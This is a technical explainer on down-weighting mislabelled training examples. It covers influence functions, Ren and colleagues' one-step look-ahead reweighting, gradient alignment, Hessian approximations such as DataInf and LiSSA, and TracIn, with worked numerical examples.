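# Down-weighting mislabelled training examples with influence estimates

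## Label noise, example weights and influence

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns from training examples, each an input paired with a label naming its class. Most large collections of examples, including standard ones such as CIFAR and ImageNet, contain some wrong labels. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, attribute these errors to human mistakes, ambiguous inputs and automated labelling systems. Wrong labels in training data are called label noise, and they can make a classifier much less accurate.

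Several training methods handle label noise by giving less weight to examples that may be mislabelled. They estimate how the model's performance would change if an example counted for slightly more or less, and they reduce the weight of examples that appear to worsen it. Statisticians call this change in performance the example's influence, and the idea is older than neural networks.

### The weighted training loss

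Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, written together as θ. For each example i, a loss ℓᵢ(θ) measures how badly the output disagrees with the label. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. A label with probability 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a label with probability 0.01 costs about 4.6. Training on n examples then means looking for the θ that makes a weighted sum small:

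L(θ) = w₁ℓ₁(θ) + w₂ℓ₂(θ) + … + wₙℓₙ(θ)

The number wᵢ is the example weight. Ordinary training uses uniform weighting, in which every weight equals 1/n. A weight of zero removes an example, and doubling a weight has the same effect on the sum as including the example twice. An optimiser moves θ in small steps against the gradient of L, the vector of rates at which the loss changes with each parameter. This gradient is the sum of the examples' gradients, each multiplied by its weight, so the weight sets how strongly each example affects training.

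In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) optimise the weights of the training examples to minimise the trained model's loss on a small trusted set with reliable labels. In one experiment, they used 1,000 trusted images alongside a noisy CIFAR training set of about 50,000. They do not allow negative weights, because increasing the loss on a training example tends to make training unstable.

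Ren and colleagues argue for using a trusted set because the training loss alone is ambiguous. An example with a high loss may have a wrong label and should get less weight, or it may belong to a rare class and should get more. Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the training set. Finding the best weights exactly would mean training a new model for every candidate set of weights, so they approximate the answer with a trial update at each training step.

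### Kinds of label noise

Nobody has a full list of the wrong labels in a large natural dataset, so experimenters usually start with a clean dataset and change some of its labels to wrong ones. The flip rate is the share of labels they change. The choice of replacement labels matters as much as the flip rate.

In uniform flips, each selected example gets a random class. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, distinguish the two versions in use. If the new label is drawn only from the incorrect classes, selecting 40% of examples makes 40% of labels wrong. If it is drawn from all classes, some examples get their true label back, and with ten classes only about 36% end up wrong. Papers are not always clear about which version they use. For example, *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) includes the true label among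 the options in its description of uniform noise but excludes it in the accompanying formula.

Background flips relabel examples of every other class as a single class. Ren and colleagues consider this realistic because human annotators may miss some objects and leave them in the background class. Background flips also unbalance the data. If there are ten equal-sized classes and 40% of each of the first nine flips to the tenth, the tenth grows to 4.6 times its original size, and 78% of the examples in it are mislabelled.

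Flipping labels to a similar class imitates mistakes such as confusing two breeds of dog. *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2026) gives each selected example the label of a related class fixed in advance. Pair-flip noise is a cruder version that uses the next class in numerical order, whether or not the two classes look alike. Baygorrea and Gomes keep the pair-flip rate below 50%, so that the correct label remains the most common one within each true class. Its margin over the next most common label is still much smaller than with uniform flips. With ten classes and a flip rate of 40%, 60% of the labels in each class stay correct under both kinds of noise, but pair-flip noise gives the other 40% to a single wrong label, while uniform noise spreads it over nine, at about 4.4% each.

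Natural annotator error follows none of these rules exactly. The flips above give every member of a class the same chance of a wrong label, but *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that ambiguous or degraded inputs are more likely to be mislabelled than clear ones of the same class. Tests on natural error usually use CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, two image sets that crowd workers relabelled. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) reports that around 18% of the labels in CIFAR-10N and 40.20% of those in CIFAR-100N are wrong. An earlier relabelling, CIFAR-10H, has only about 5% wrong labels, partly because its makers removed careless annotators. Natural datasets can also contain inputs that belong to none of the classes, so any label they receive is wrong.

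### Early learning and memorisation

Large networks can fit wrong labels. Zhang and others (2017) showed that they can fit even random labels almost perfectly. This requires memorisation, which means fitting an example's label individually, without support from similar examples. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) asked whether networks treat real data the same way. They trained a network for one epoch (one pass through the training data) from 100 different random starting points. With real data, the network consistently classified some examples correctly and others incorrectly, whatever the starting point. With random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks first learn simple patterns shared by many examples and memorise afterwards.

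Baygorrea and Gomes recently measured how quickly a network memorises wrong labels. They trained a network with 669,706 parameters on the 60,000 handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, with labels flipped uniformly to incorrect classes. At a flip rate of 40%, the network after five epochs predicted the true digit for 95.7% of the mislabelled training images, although it had been trained only on the wrong labels for those images. Test accuracy peaked at about the same time. The network had memorised half of the wrong labels by epoch 20 and nine in ten by epoch 45.

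| Flip rate | Best test accuracy | Test accuracy after 200 epochs | Wrong labels memorised after 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 98.5% | – |
| 20% | 97.3% | 85.5% | 97.9% |
| 40% | 96.5% | 65.9% | 98.0% |
| 60% | 94.8% | 43.0% | 97.4% |
| 80% | 86.3% | 20.0% | 96.2% |

So most of the damage comes late in training. At a flip rate of 40%, the noise lowers accuracy by about two percentage points at the best epoch and by more than thirty at the end. The network and the dataset are both small, but *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) shows the same two phases in a deeper image network on CIFAR-10.

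Liu and colleagues also explain why correct labels are learned before wrong ones. With cross-entropy, an example's gradient contains the factor *p* − *y*, the model's predicted probabilities minus the label (written as 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest). At the start this factor has a similar size for every example, so the correctly labelled majority determines the direction of the step. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) notes that the gradients from wrong labels also tend to point in inconsistent directions and partly cancel. Later, once the model gives 95% probability to the true class, the entry for that class is 0.05 in size for a correctly labelled example and 0.95 for a mislabelled one, nineteen times as much. Even with only 10% of labels wrong, these entries would then add up to about twice as much for the mislabelled examples as for the correctly labelled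 ones. Liu and colleagues prove that both phases occur in a simple linear classifier when the inputs have nearly as many dimensions as there are examples. The many directions unrelated to the true class boundary let the classifier fit every wrong label.

Memorising a wrong label lowers test accuracy because the model has to change its output around that input, so new inputs nearby get the wrong class too. In a related measurement, Arpit and colleagues found that far more validation images lay close to a class boundary in networks trained on noise. Near a boundary, a small change to the image changes the prediction.

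Networks do not always learn correct labels before wrong ones, and memorising wrong labels does not always harm generalisation. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models learning arithmetic first gave the correct sums, even for training items with a wrong answer, and later memorised the wrong answers. They still ended with near-perfect accuracy on new sums. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) found that small networks trained on modular addition fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the correct ones in the first epochs, as did a three-layer network on MNIST. They used full-batch training, in which every update uses the entire training set, while most practical training uses small random batches. Early learning of correct labels is common enough to build methods on, but it depends on the data and the training procedure.

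### Influence

Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the training loss when each of the n examples has weight 1/n. If we raise the weight of example i to 1/n + ε and train to the minimum again, the parameters change a little, and so does any other loss V(θ). The influence of example i on V is the derivative of V with respect to ε at ε = 0, which is the rate at which V changes as the example gains weight.

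Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a classical formula for this derivative to modern machine learning. Its derivation is short. At the old minimum the gradient of L is zero. At the new minimum, a small step Δ away, the gradient of L plus ε times the example's own gradient must be zero. For small steps the gradient of L changes by HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. So HΔ + ε∇ℓᵢ ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ. The chain rule turns this movement of the parameters into a change in V:

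influence of i on V = −∇V(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂)

The rightmost factor, ∇ℓᵢ, is the example's own gradient. It is large when the model fits the label badly, which is one reason wrong labels tend to have large influence. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, shrinks the parameter change in directions where the training loss curves steeply, because moving that way would greatly raise the loss on the other examples, and allows a large change where the loss is nearly flat. ∇V converts the parameter change into a change in the chosen loss. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters against the gradient.

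Leaving the Hessian out of the influence formula can give misleading results. Koh and Liang trained a simple model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed influences on a test image of a 7. Without H⁻¹, every training 7 appeared to help and every 1 to hurt. With the full formula, many of the harmful images turned out to be 7s that the model treated as very different from the test image.

Removing an example means lowering its weight by 1/n, so the formula predicts that V will change by −1/n times the influence. The derivation assumes a smooth, strictly convex training loss and a model trained to the minimum of that loss. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, and their Hessian may have no usable inverse. Koh and Liang damp the Hessian by adding a small multiple of the identity matrix. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) describes a related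 matrix that damping always makes invertible. The Hessian's size is also an obstacle, since the full matrix for the MNIST network above would have about 450 billion entries.

Papers differ on the sign of influence. From here on, a positive influence means that giving the example more weight raises the chosen loss, so helpful examples have negative influence. Zhu and Cangelosi use the same convention. So do Koh and Liang, but they often plot the negative so that helpful examples come out on top. A simpler score, gradient alignment, is the dot product of ∇ℓᵢ with the gradient of the trusted loss. Replacing H with the identity matrix in the influence formula gives exactly minus this score, so a positive alignment means the example is helpful.

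The meaning of the score depends on V. If V is the loss over the trusted set, the score is validation influence, which estimates whether an example helps the model on data with reliable labels. If V is the example's own loss, the score is self-influence. When H has only positive curvature, more weight on an example always improves the fit to that example, so self-influence is never positive and only its magnitude is informative. A large magnitude means that the model fits the label mainly because that example is in the training set, which is a sign of memorisation. Self-influence needs no trusted labels, and Koh and Liang used it to decide which emails in a spam dataset a person should check first. But a rare example with a correct label can have self-influence as large in magnitude as a mislabelled one.

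"Harmful" has an equally narrow meaning for validation influence. An example is harmful if it raises the chosen loss, even if its label is right. Koh and Liang constructed a case of this with hospital records. They trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would be readmitted, after removing 20 of the 24 young children from the training data. None of those 20 had been readmitted, but three of the remaining four had, so the model misjudged many children in the test set. For one such child, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient, and the three readmitted ones were strongly harmful even though their records were correct.

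### Roots in robust statistics

Robust statistics studies estimates that a few bad observations cannot ruin. Huber, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted 1992), constructed estimators that lie between the sample mean, which one extreme value can shift greatly, and the sample median, which hardly moves. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied the influence curve, "essentially the first derivative of an estimator", which describes how an estimate responds to a little extra weight at any given value. Huber (1972), in *The 1972 Wald Lecture Robust Statistics*, had already listed this curve among the basic tools of the field.

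Koh and Liang's formula reproduces the influence curve for the mean. The mean minimises the average of ½(xᵢ − θ)², whose second derivative is 1, so extra weight on an observation x moves the estimate at the rate x − θ̂, which grows without limit as x moves away from the mean. Huber bounded this influence by using a loss that is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Statisticians call an estimator B-robust if its influence function is bounded. Genton and Rousseeuw (1995) apply this definition to estimates of spread in *The change-of-variance function of M-estimators of scale under general contamination*. In later "redescending" estimators, the influence falls back to zero for gross outliers, in effect giving them no weight.

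Cross-entropy resembles Huber's loss more than a redescending loss, whose slope returns to zero for large errors. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to the model's raw class scores never exceeds 1 in size, but it stays close to 1 when the model assigns the label a very low probability, so a mislabelled example can keep affecting the model throughout training. Example weights can bring the slope back to zero for such examples.

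Other statisticians diagnosed a fitted regression by changing the weight of one case and observing how the fit changed. Cook (1986) suspected that Hampel's curve hindered this work more than it helped, because the curve depends on the true distribution behind the data. Koh and Liang adopted their formula from this diagnostic tradition, and it needs only the training set and a loss to measure. Classical robust estimators weight an observation by its distance from the rest of the same data. They therefore face the ambiguity that Ren and colleagues described, because a rare example and a wrong one can lie equally far out. Validation influence instead measures how an observation affects the model's loss on examples whose labels someone has checked.

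## Computing a weight from one look-ahead training step

Ren and colleagues avoid training a new model for every candidate set of weights by solving a much smaller problem at each training step. For each example in the current batch, their algorithm estimates how giving it a little weight in the next update would change the trusted loss. It computes the weights from scratch for every update, so an example can have zero weight early in training and a large one later.

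### The algorithm

Let θ be the current parameters, α the learning rate, ℓᵢ the loss on training example i, and V the mean loss over a batch of trusted examples. One training step goes as follows.

1. Sample a batch of n training examples and a batch of m trusted examples.
2. Give every training example i a trial weight εᵢ, and set all the trial weights to zero.
3. Take a look-ahead step with these weights: θ̂(ε) = θ − α(ε₁∇ℓ₁(θ) + … + εₙ∇ℓₙ(θ)).
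4. Compute the trusted loss V at θ̂(ε) and differentiate it with respect to each εᵢ. Minus this derivative is the raw weight uᵢ.
5. Replace every negative raw weight with zero.
6. Divide the results by their sum, so that they add up to one. These are the example weights wᵢ.
7. Return to θ and make the real update, using the gradient w₁∇ℓ₁(θ) + … + wₙ∇ℓₙ(θ).

The look-ahead step defines how the parameters would move if one of the trial weights rose above zero. The trial weights are all zero, so the step leaves the parameters where they were, but automatic differentiation software records how the parameters depend on the weights and uses this in step 4. *Reimplementation of Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Patil, Boardley and colleagues, 2024), a small reimplementation, takes the look-ahead step on a temporary copy of the model so that it cannot change the real parameters.

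Because the weights start at zero, the algorithm also scores each example against the current model, without assuming anything about the rest of the batch. Zhang and Pfister (2021), in *Learning Fast Sample Re-weighting Without Reward Data*, instead start from equal weights, so their look-ahead step moves the parameters, and they measure the effect of a change in weight after an ordinary update.

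In their CIFAR experiments, Ren and colleagues used training batches of 100. They suggest the trusted batch can be the entire trusted set when that set is small, and they assume the training set includes the trusted examples. The look-ahead step is always plain gradient descent, whereas the real update can use any optimiser. Ren and colleagues used one with momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates, so their look-ahead step only approximates the real update.

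### Why the raw weight is gradient alignment

Suppose we raise the trial weight of example i from zero to a small number h. The look-ahead parameters then move by −αh∇ℓᵢ(θ). A small movement of the parameters changes V by the dot product of that movement with ∇V, so the trusted loss changes by −αh∇V(θ)·∇ℓᵢ(θ). Dividing by h gives the derivative, and reversing its sign gives the raw weight:

uᵢ = α ∇V(θ)·∇ℓᵢ(θ)

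This is the gradient alignment of example i multiplied by the learning rate, so it is positive for helpful examples and negative for harmful ones.

Ren and colleagues describe this analysis as similar to Koh and Liang's, except that the model takes a single step instead of training to its new minimum. The calculation therefore needs no Hessian and doesn't require the model to be near a minimum, so the score can be used from the first training step onwards. However, it captures only the example's immediate effect, and Koh and Liang's test with handwritten digits showed that leaving out the Hessian can make a harmful example look helpful.

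The formula is exact for an infinitely small trial weight, but real updates have a finite size. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, measured the resulting error when training the language model GPT-2. They predicted how the loss on a validation example would change if only part of a batch contributed to the update. Adding up the gradient dot products gave a relative error generally below 10%, and including second derivatives brought it below 4%. So at ordinary learning rates, the dot product describes a single step fairly well, at least for models like GPT-2.

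Adding up dot products ignores overlap between examples. If a batch contains ten near-copies of one helpful image, each copy gets a high weight, although the second copy teaches the model less than the first. *Dr. Post-Training* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the missing term for the related problem of choosing which examples in a batch to keep. The term is a penalty that grows with the dot products between the training examples' gradients. Many selection methods leave it out because it makes the decision to keep one example depend on which others are kept.

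The alignment is a dot product, so it depends on the gradient's length as well as its direction. An example the model already fits well has a short gradient and so gets a small weight, even if its label is correct. A low weight is therefore weak evidence of a wrong label. A negative raw weight is stronger evidence, but step 5 discards its size.

### Similar inputs times similar error signals

The alignment has a simple form inside a neural network. A fully connected layer multiplies its input vector a by a parameter matrix to produce an output vector. During the backward pass, training computes the layer's error signal g, the derivative of the loss with respect to each output. The parameter connecting input p to output q then has the gradient a_p g_q.

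To find the alignment between training example i and trusted example j in this layer, we multiply their gradients for each parameter and add the results. The sum runs over all pairs of inputs and outputs, and it splits into two factors:

(aᵢ·aⱼ) × (gᵢ·gⱼ)

Summing this product over all layers and averaging over the trusted batch gives the full alignment. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two dot products of 1,000 numbers each replace one dot product of a million numbers.

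The first factor is large when the two examples have similar inputs to the layer, and the second is positive when they need similar corrections to its output. If a photograph of a cat is mislabelled "dog", its layer inputs resemble those of a trusted cat photograph, but its error signal at the final layer pushes the output towards "dog" while the trusted one pushes it towards "cat". The product is negative, so the mislabelled photograph's weight falls. A picture unlike anything in the trusted set tends to have an alignment near zero whatever its label, because the first factor is small.

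Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, obtain a similar product for a whole network trained with squared error. They multiply the example's error by its similarity to each trusted example and by the error on that trusted example. Once the model fits the trusted set closely, the errors on the trusted examples approach zero, and so do all the raw weights. The weights can then be too small to distinguish from approximation error.

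Layers contribute unequally to the sum. Zhang and Pfister compared several layers of a wide residual network, a common type of image classifier, and concluded that most of the change in the weights came from the last layer. Hu and colleagues found a similar imbalance in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model. In each of four fine-tuning tasks, one layer near the input produced scores 22 to 38 times as large as those from the next largest type of layer in the same block. The overall ranking of examples largely followed that layer's ranking. Some attention layers ranked the examples almost independently of it, with average rank correlations of at most 0.22. A single weight for the whole model can therefore reflect what is useful to one layer and be nearly irrelevant to others. Hu and colleagues address this by selecting examples separately for each layer.

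### Negative weights, rescaling and empty batches

Negative weights make training unstable because cross-entropy has no upper limit. The optimiser could keep lowering the weighted sum indefinitely by giving a negatively weighted example's label less and less probability, and the gradient would not vanish. Setting negative weights to zero avoids this by leaving those examples out of that step's update.

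A drawback of step 5 is that it gives every harmful example zero weight, whether it is an obvious mistake or a correct but unusual example with a slightly negative alignment. Zhang and Pfister use a gentler rule in their experiments on unbalanced classes, where low-scoring examples may be rare ones needed for training. They shift all the weights up until the lowest is positive, then rescale them. Under label noise, the same rule would leave some weight on every wrong label.

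Rescaling keeps the total weight equal to that of an ordinary batch, in which n examples have a weight of 1/n each. Without it, the raw weights would also change the learning rate. For instance, halving every gradient would cut every alignment to a quarter, so the update would shrink to an eighth of its size instead of a half. Ren and colleagues add that a one-step look-ahead may favour a learning rate that is too low. Rescaling also removes the need to tune a second step size. Their full formula multiplies every raw weight by this step size, so dividing by the sum of the weights cancels it.

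After rescaling, only the relative sizes of the alignments within a batch matter. This can concentrate the update on very few examples. If only one example in a batch of 100 has a positive alignment, it gets a weight of 1, a hundred times what it would get under equal weighting, however small that alignment is. Once the model fits the trusted set, the raw weights become small, but dividing by their sum scales them back up, along with any errors in them.

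If every alignment is zero or negative, the sum in step 6 is zero and the division is undefined. Ren and colleagues add a term to the denominator that equals one in this case and zero otherwise, so all the weights are zero and the batch contributes no gradient. The parameters can still move a little if the optimiser has momentum. Such batches are rare unless they are small. If each example independently had an even chance of a negative alignment, a batch of eight would have no positive alignments about once in 256 steps, and a batch of 100 practically never.

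### A calculation with four examples

Consider logistic regression with two inputs, no intercept and classes 0 and 1. The gradient for an example with input x and label y is (p − y)x, where p is the predicted probability of class 1. All parameters start at zero, so p is 0.5 for every input. The gradient is therefore −0.5x for an example labelled 1 and 0.5x for an example labelled 0.

Suppose the trusted batch contains the inputs (1, 0.3) from class 1 and (−1, 0.3) from class 0. Their gradients are (−0.5, −0.15) and (−0.5, 0.15), with a mean of (−0.5, 0). The training batch has four examples, one of which, C, belongs to class 1 but has the wrong label.

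| Example | Input | Label | Gradient | Alignment | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.2) | 1 | (−0.5, −0.1) | 0.25 | 0.417 |
| B | (1, −0.4) | 1 | (−0.5, 0.2) | 0.25 | 0.417 |
| C | (0.8, 0) | 0 (wrong) | (0.4, 0) | −0.2 | 0 |
| D | (−0.4, −1) | 0 | (−0.2, −0.5) | 0.1 | 0.167 |

The alignment of A is (−0.5)(−0.5) + (0)(−0.1) = 0.25. The alignment of C is negative, so its weight becomes zero. The remaining three alignments sum to 0.6, and dividing each by 0.6 gives the weights in the last column.

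Logistic regression is a single layer, so the product of similarities gives the same answer for C. C's input has a dot product of 0.8 with the trusted example from class 1, and their error signals are 0.5 and −0.5, which gives −0.2. With the trusted example from class 0, the dot product is −0.8 and both error signals are 0.5, which again gives −0.2.

Under uniform weighting, the averaged gradient is (−0.2, −0.1). The new weights change it to (−0.45, −0.042). The first component more than doubles because C no longer cancels part of the contribution from A and B. The update also becomes about twice as long, so rescaling keeps the total weight constant but not the step length.

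With a learning rate of 1, one step lowers the trusted loss from 0.693 to 0.598 with uniform weights and to 0.493 with the new weights. The dot products predict falls of 0.1 and 0.225, and the actual falls are 0.095 and 0.200. Most of the gain comes from removing C, because giving A, B and D equal weights of one third would raise the predicted fall to 0.2.

Putting all the weight on A would increase the predicted fall further, to 0.25, the most that any weights summing to one can achieve here. But the update would then depend on a single example, including its peculiarities. Weights proportional to alignment give slightly less immediate improvement but spread the update over more data.

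D has a correct label but gets less than its uniform share of 0.25. Most of its gradient lies along the second parameter, where the two trusted gradients cancel. These two examples alone provide no evidence that this direction is useful. A different trusted batch could easily have given D more weight.

### What the weights cost

An ordinary training step has one forward pass, which computes the predictions, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. The algorithm runs both passes on the training batch and both on the trusted batch. It then runs another backward pass through the training batch's backward pass to reach the trial weights, and a final backward pass for the real update. Ren and colleagues estimate that the algorithm takes about three times as long as ordinary training. They suggest using a smaller trusted batch to save time, and they argue that the extra time is worthwhile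 because users no longer have to choose a stopping time or tune other settings.

Later measurements were higher. Zhang and Pfister reimplemented the algorithm and timed it on three image networks, where it took 4.2 to 5.4 times as long as ordinary training. It also used 54% to 270% more graphics memory, because the software has to keep the intermediate results of the look-ahead step for the second backward pass. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) report in *Faster Meta Update Strategy for Noise-Robust Deep Learning* that methods of this family take three to seven times as long as ordinary training. They profiled a related algorithm, which learns a function from losses to weights, and found that the backward pass from the trusted loss took more than 80% of the computing time.

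The alignment is a sum over layers, so leaving some out reduces the computation. Zhang and Pfister use only the last layer in their own method, which adds 47% to 87% to the training time. When they applied the same restriction to the original algorithm on CIFAR-10, accuracy changed little. Xu and colleagues train a small additional network to choose the layers, which cut the original algorithm's time per step from 839 to 244 milliseconds, with slightly higher accuracy in their tests. The imbalance that Hu and colleagues found in a language model suggests that the layers worth keeping may differ between types of network.

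More recent methods avoid the second backward pass. It is a convenient way to obtain the alignments, but it isn't necessary because the formula for uᵢ contains only first derivatives. However, ordinary training computes the sum of the gradients in a batch without storing each one. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) points out that storing them individually would take memory equal to the batch size times the number of parameters. For a batch of 100 and a model with a billion parameters, that is 100 billion numbers.

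The layer-by-layer product solves this because it needs only the layer inputs and error signals, which training already computes. Researchers call it a ghost dot product because it never builds the individual gradients in memory. Wang and colleagues use it to compute all the dot products in one backward pass, and with enough graphics memory their method runs as fast as ordinary training. *PRISM* (2026) applies the ghost dot product to language-model fine-tuning and computes the dot products between all pairs of examples in a batch, which also captures the overlap between examples that single alignments miss.

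The calculation is more complicated for text, because a language model processes an example as a sequence of tokens, roughly words or parts of words, and a layer's gradient is a sum over them. The ghost dot product then has to compare every token of the training example with every token of the trusted one, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the text length. Hu and colleagues calculate that for a layer 2,048 units wide and one trusted example, it is more efficient than building the gradients directly only up to about 1,000 tokens. For longer texts, they either sum the trusted example's gradient over its tokens first and then multiply it by each training token's input and error signal, or compress the gradients and accept approximate scores.

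They also process the training and trusted examples together in one batch and keep the layer inputs and error signals until they have computed both the scores and the update, so each step takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step. Their method selects examples instead of weighting them, but the same stored quantities would give a weighted update.

Very large models are split across many processors during training, so no single processor holds a complete gradient. *DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a software framework for controlling how language models use their training data, reassembles the gradients from their parts. To limit the overhead, it does this only at intervals and reuses the resulting decisions for several steps. It offers gradient-based methods for selecting examples, but its only built-in method for reweighting them uses the training loss, which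 alone cannot distinguish a mislabelled example from a rare one.

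## Other influence estimates and how a score becomes a weight

The look-ahead step measures an example's effect on only the next update. Later training can weaken or reverse that effect, so other estimates account for more of the training run.

### How an early update carries through later steps

Suppose plain gradient descent takes T steps with learning rate α and ends at parameters θ_T. A little extra weight on example i moves the parameters slightly further along −∇ℓᵢ whenever training uses the example. This extra displacement then passes through all the later steps. If H is the Hessian of the training loss at a given step, that step multiplies a small displacement by I − αH, where I is the identity matrix. Adding up every use of the example gives its influence on the trusted loss V:

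influence of i on V = −α Σₜ ∇V(θ_T)ᵀ Pₜ ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ)

The sum runs over the steps t that use example i, and Pₜ is the product of the matrices I − αH for all steps after t. In a direction with curvature h, each later step multiplies the displacement by 1 − αh. With α = 0.1 and h = 5, each step halves the displacement, so about a thousandth of it remains after ten steps. With h = 0.01, about 99% remains.

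If T is 1, there are no later steps, and the formula gives minus the learning rate times the gradient alignment, as in the look-ahead algorithm. If the model keeps training near a minimum, where H hardly changes, the sum α(I + (I − αH) + (I − αH)² + …) approaches H⁻¹, and the formula becomes Koh and Liang's. Most of the estimates below drop or approximate some part of this sum.

### Hessian-based scores

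Koh and Liang's formula can be evaluated without computing the whole inverse Hessian, by solving (H + λI)s = ∇V once for the vector s, where λ is the damping constant. The same s is then used to score every training example as −s·∇ℓᵢ. Self-influence takes more computation because each example needs its own solution.

*DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual simplifications, which are to treat each layer separately and to replace the Hessian with the average of the matrices ∇ℓᵢ∇ℓᵢᵀ. This average needs only first derivatives. For cross-entropy, it matches the Hessian in expectation if the labels follow the model's predicted probabilities, but wrong labels generally don't. A mislabelled example with a large gradient therefore adds apparent curvature in the direction of that gradient, which makes the example's own score smaller. Even for one layer with a million parameters,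 the matrix has a trillion entries, so the methods differ mainly in how they avoid building or inverting it.

To find s, LiSSA starts with s = ∇V and repeatedly replaces s with ∇V + (I − H − λI)s. This adds up the series above term by term with a learning rate of 1, so ten rounds simulate about ten more training steps. In a direction with curvature 0.5 (including damping), the multiplier on ∇V goes from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and soon nears the correct value, 2. With a curvature of 0.01, ten rounds bring it only to 10.5 instead of the correct 100. Kwon and colleagues used ten rounds in their comparisons. Stopping early understates an example's effect in flat directions, where that effect lasts longest.

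DataInf, their own method, needs no repetition. It inverts a separate damped matrix for each training example and averages the inverses, instead of inverting the average matrix. Each inverse has a simple closed form, so the score for a layer contains only dot products:

(1/λ) × [average over j of (∇V·∇ℓⱼ)(∇ℓⱼ·∇ℓᵢ) / (λ + ∇ℓⱼ·∇ℓⱼ) − ∇V·∇ℓᵢ]

The last term is minus the gradient alignment, and the average corrects it for directions that other training examples also cover. DataInf's operation count is proportional to the number of examples times the number of parameters. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that an efficient version of LiSSA scales the same way, so the advantage over LiSSA is that DataInf needs no repeated rounds.

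Averaging the inverses introduces an error. With one parameter, two examples with gradients 1 and 3, and λ = 1, the correct inverse is 1/(5 + 1) ≈ 0.17, but DataInf's average of 1/2 and 1/10 is 0.3. Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on the error that grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer. They therefore recommend the method for LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes the original model and trains small added matrices. On the language model RoBERTa-large, DataInf's scores correlated better with the exact formula than those from LiSSA or plain dot products. The correlation generally fell as the added matrices grew.

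Kronecker-factored curvature, like the ghost dot product, works with a layer's input a and error signal g. It estimates the averages of aaᵀ and ggᵀ separately and combines them. This is exact only if inputs and error signals vary independently, but inverting the curvature matrix then takes much less computation. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it replaces one matrix of a trillion entries with two of a million each. A refinement called EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of these two matrices and re-estimates the curvature along them.

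LoRA makes all these calculations smaller. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025), fine-tuning changes only about 1.2 million parameters of the language model LLaMA-3.2-1B, or 0.12% of them. The other parameters can be left out of the scores because fine-tuning doesn't change them. The full Hessian for the 1.2 million would still have about 1.4 trillion entries, so the method solves the linear system for s without computing an inverse.

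### TracIn and plain dot products

TracIn uses the training run instead of the Hessian to estimate influence. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts from an ideal case in which every update uses one example. An example's influence is the total fall in test loss over the updates that used it, and these influences add up exactly to the fall in test loss over the whole run. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls this ideal unrealistic because training on one example at a time would be far too slow.

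The practical version uses checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training. With trusted examples in place of test examples, the score is

TracIn score of i = Σₖ ηₖ ∇V(θₖ)·∇ℓᵢ(θₖ)

where θₖ is a checkpoint and ηₖ is the learning rate at that time. A positive score means the example is helpful, as with gradient alignment. Compared with the full formula, TracIn leaves out Pₜ, so it ignores what later steps do to an earlier displacement. It also uses the trusted gradient at each checkpoint instead of the one at the end.

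Garima and colleagues checked the individual approximations on a small network trained on MNIST. For single updates, the dot products had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss. The choice of checkpoints mattered more. Scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than those from the last checkpoint, because gradients are small once the loss levels off. On CIFAR-10, using different checkpoints also revealed mislabelled images from different classes, with more deer and frogs at an early checkpoint and more trucks at a later one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise warns that relying on selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

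TracIn and Hessian-based scores also measure different things. If a dataset contains two near-copies of an image, deleting one changes the trained model very little, so its influence in Koh and Liang's sense is small. TracIn scores each copy by the updates it contributed. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) mentions that TracIn overestimates the scores of outliers with very large gradients. Dividing each dot product by the lengths of the two gradients removes this effect, but it also discards the information that the model fits an example badly.

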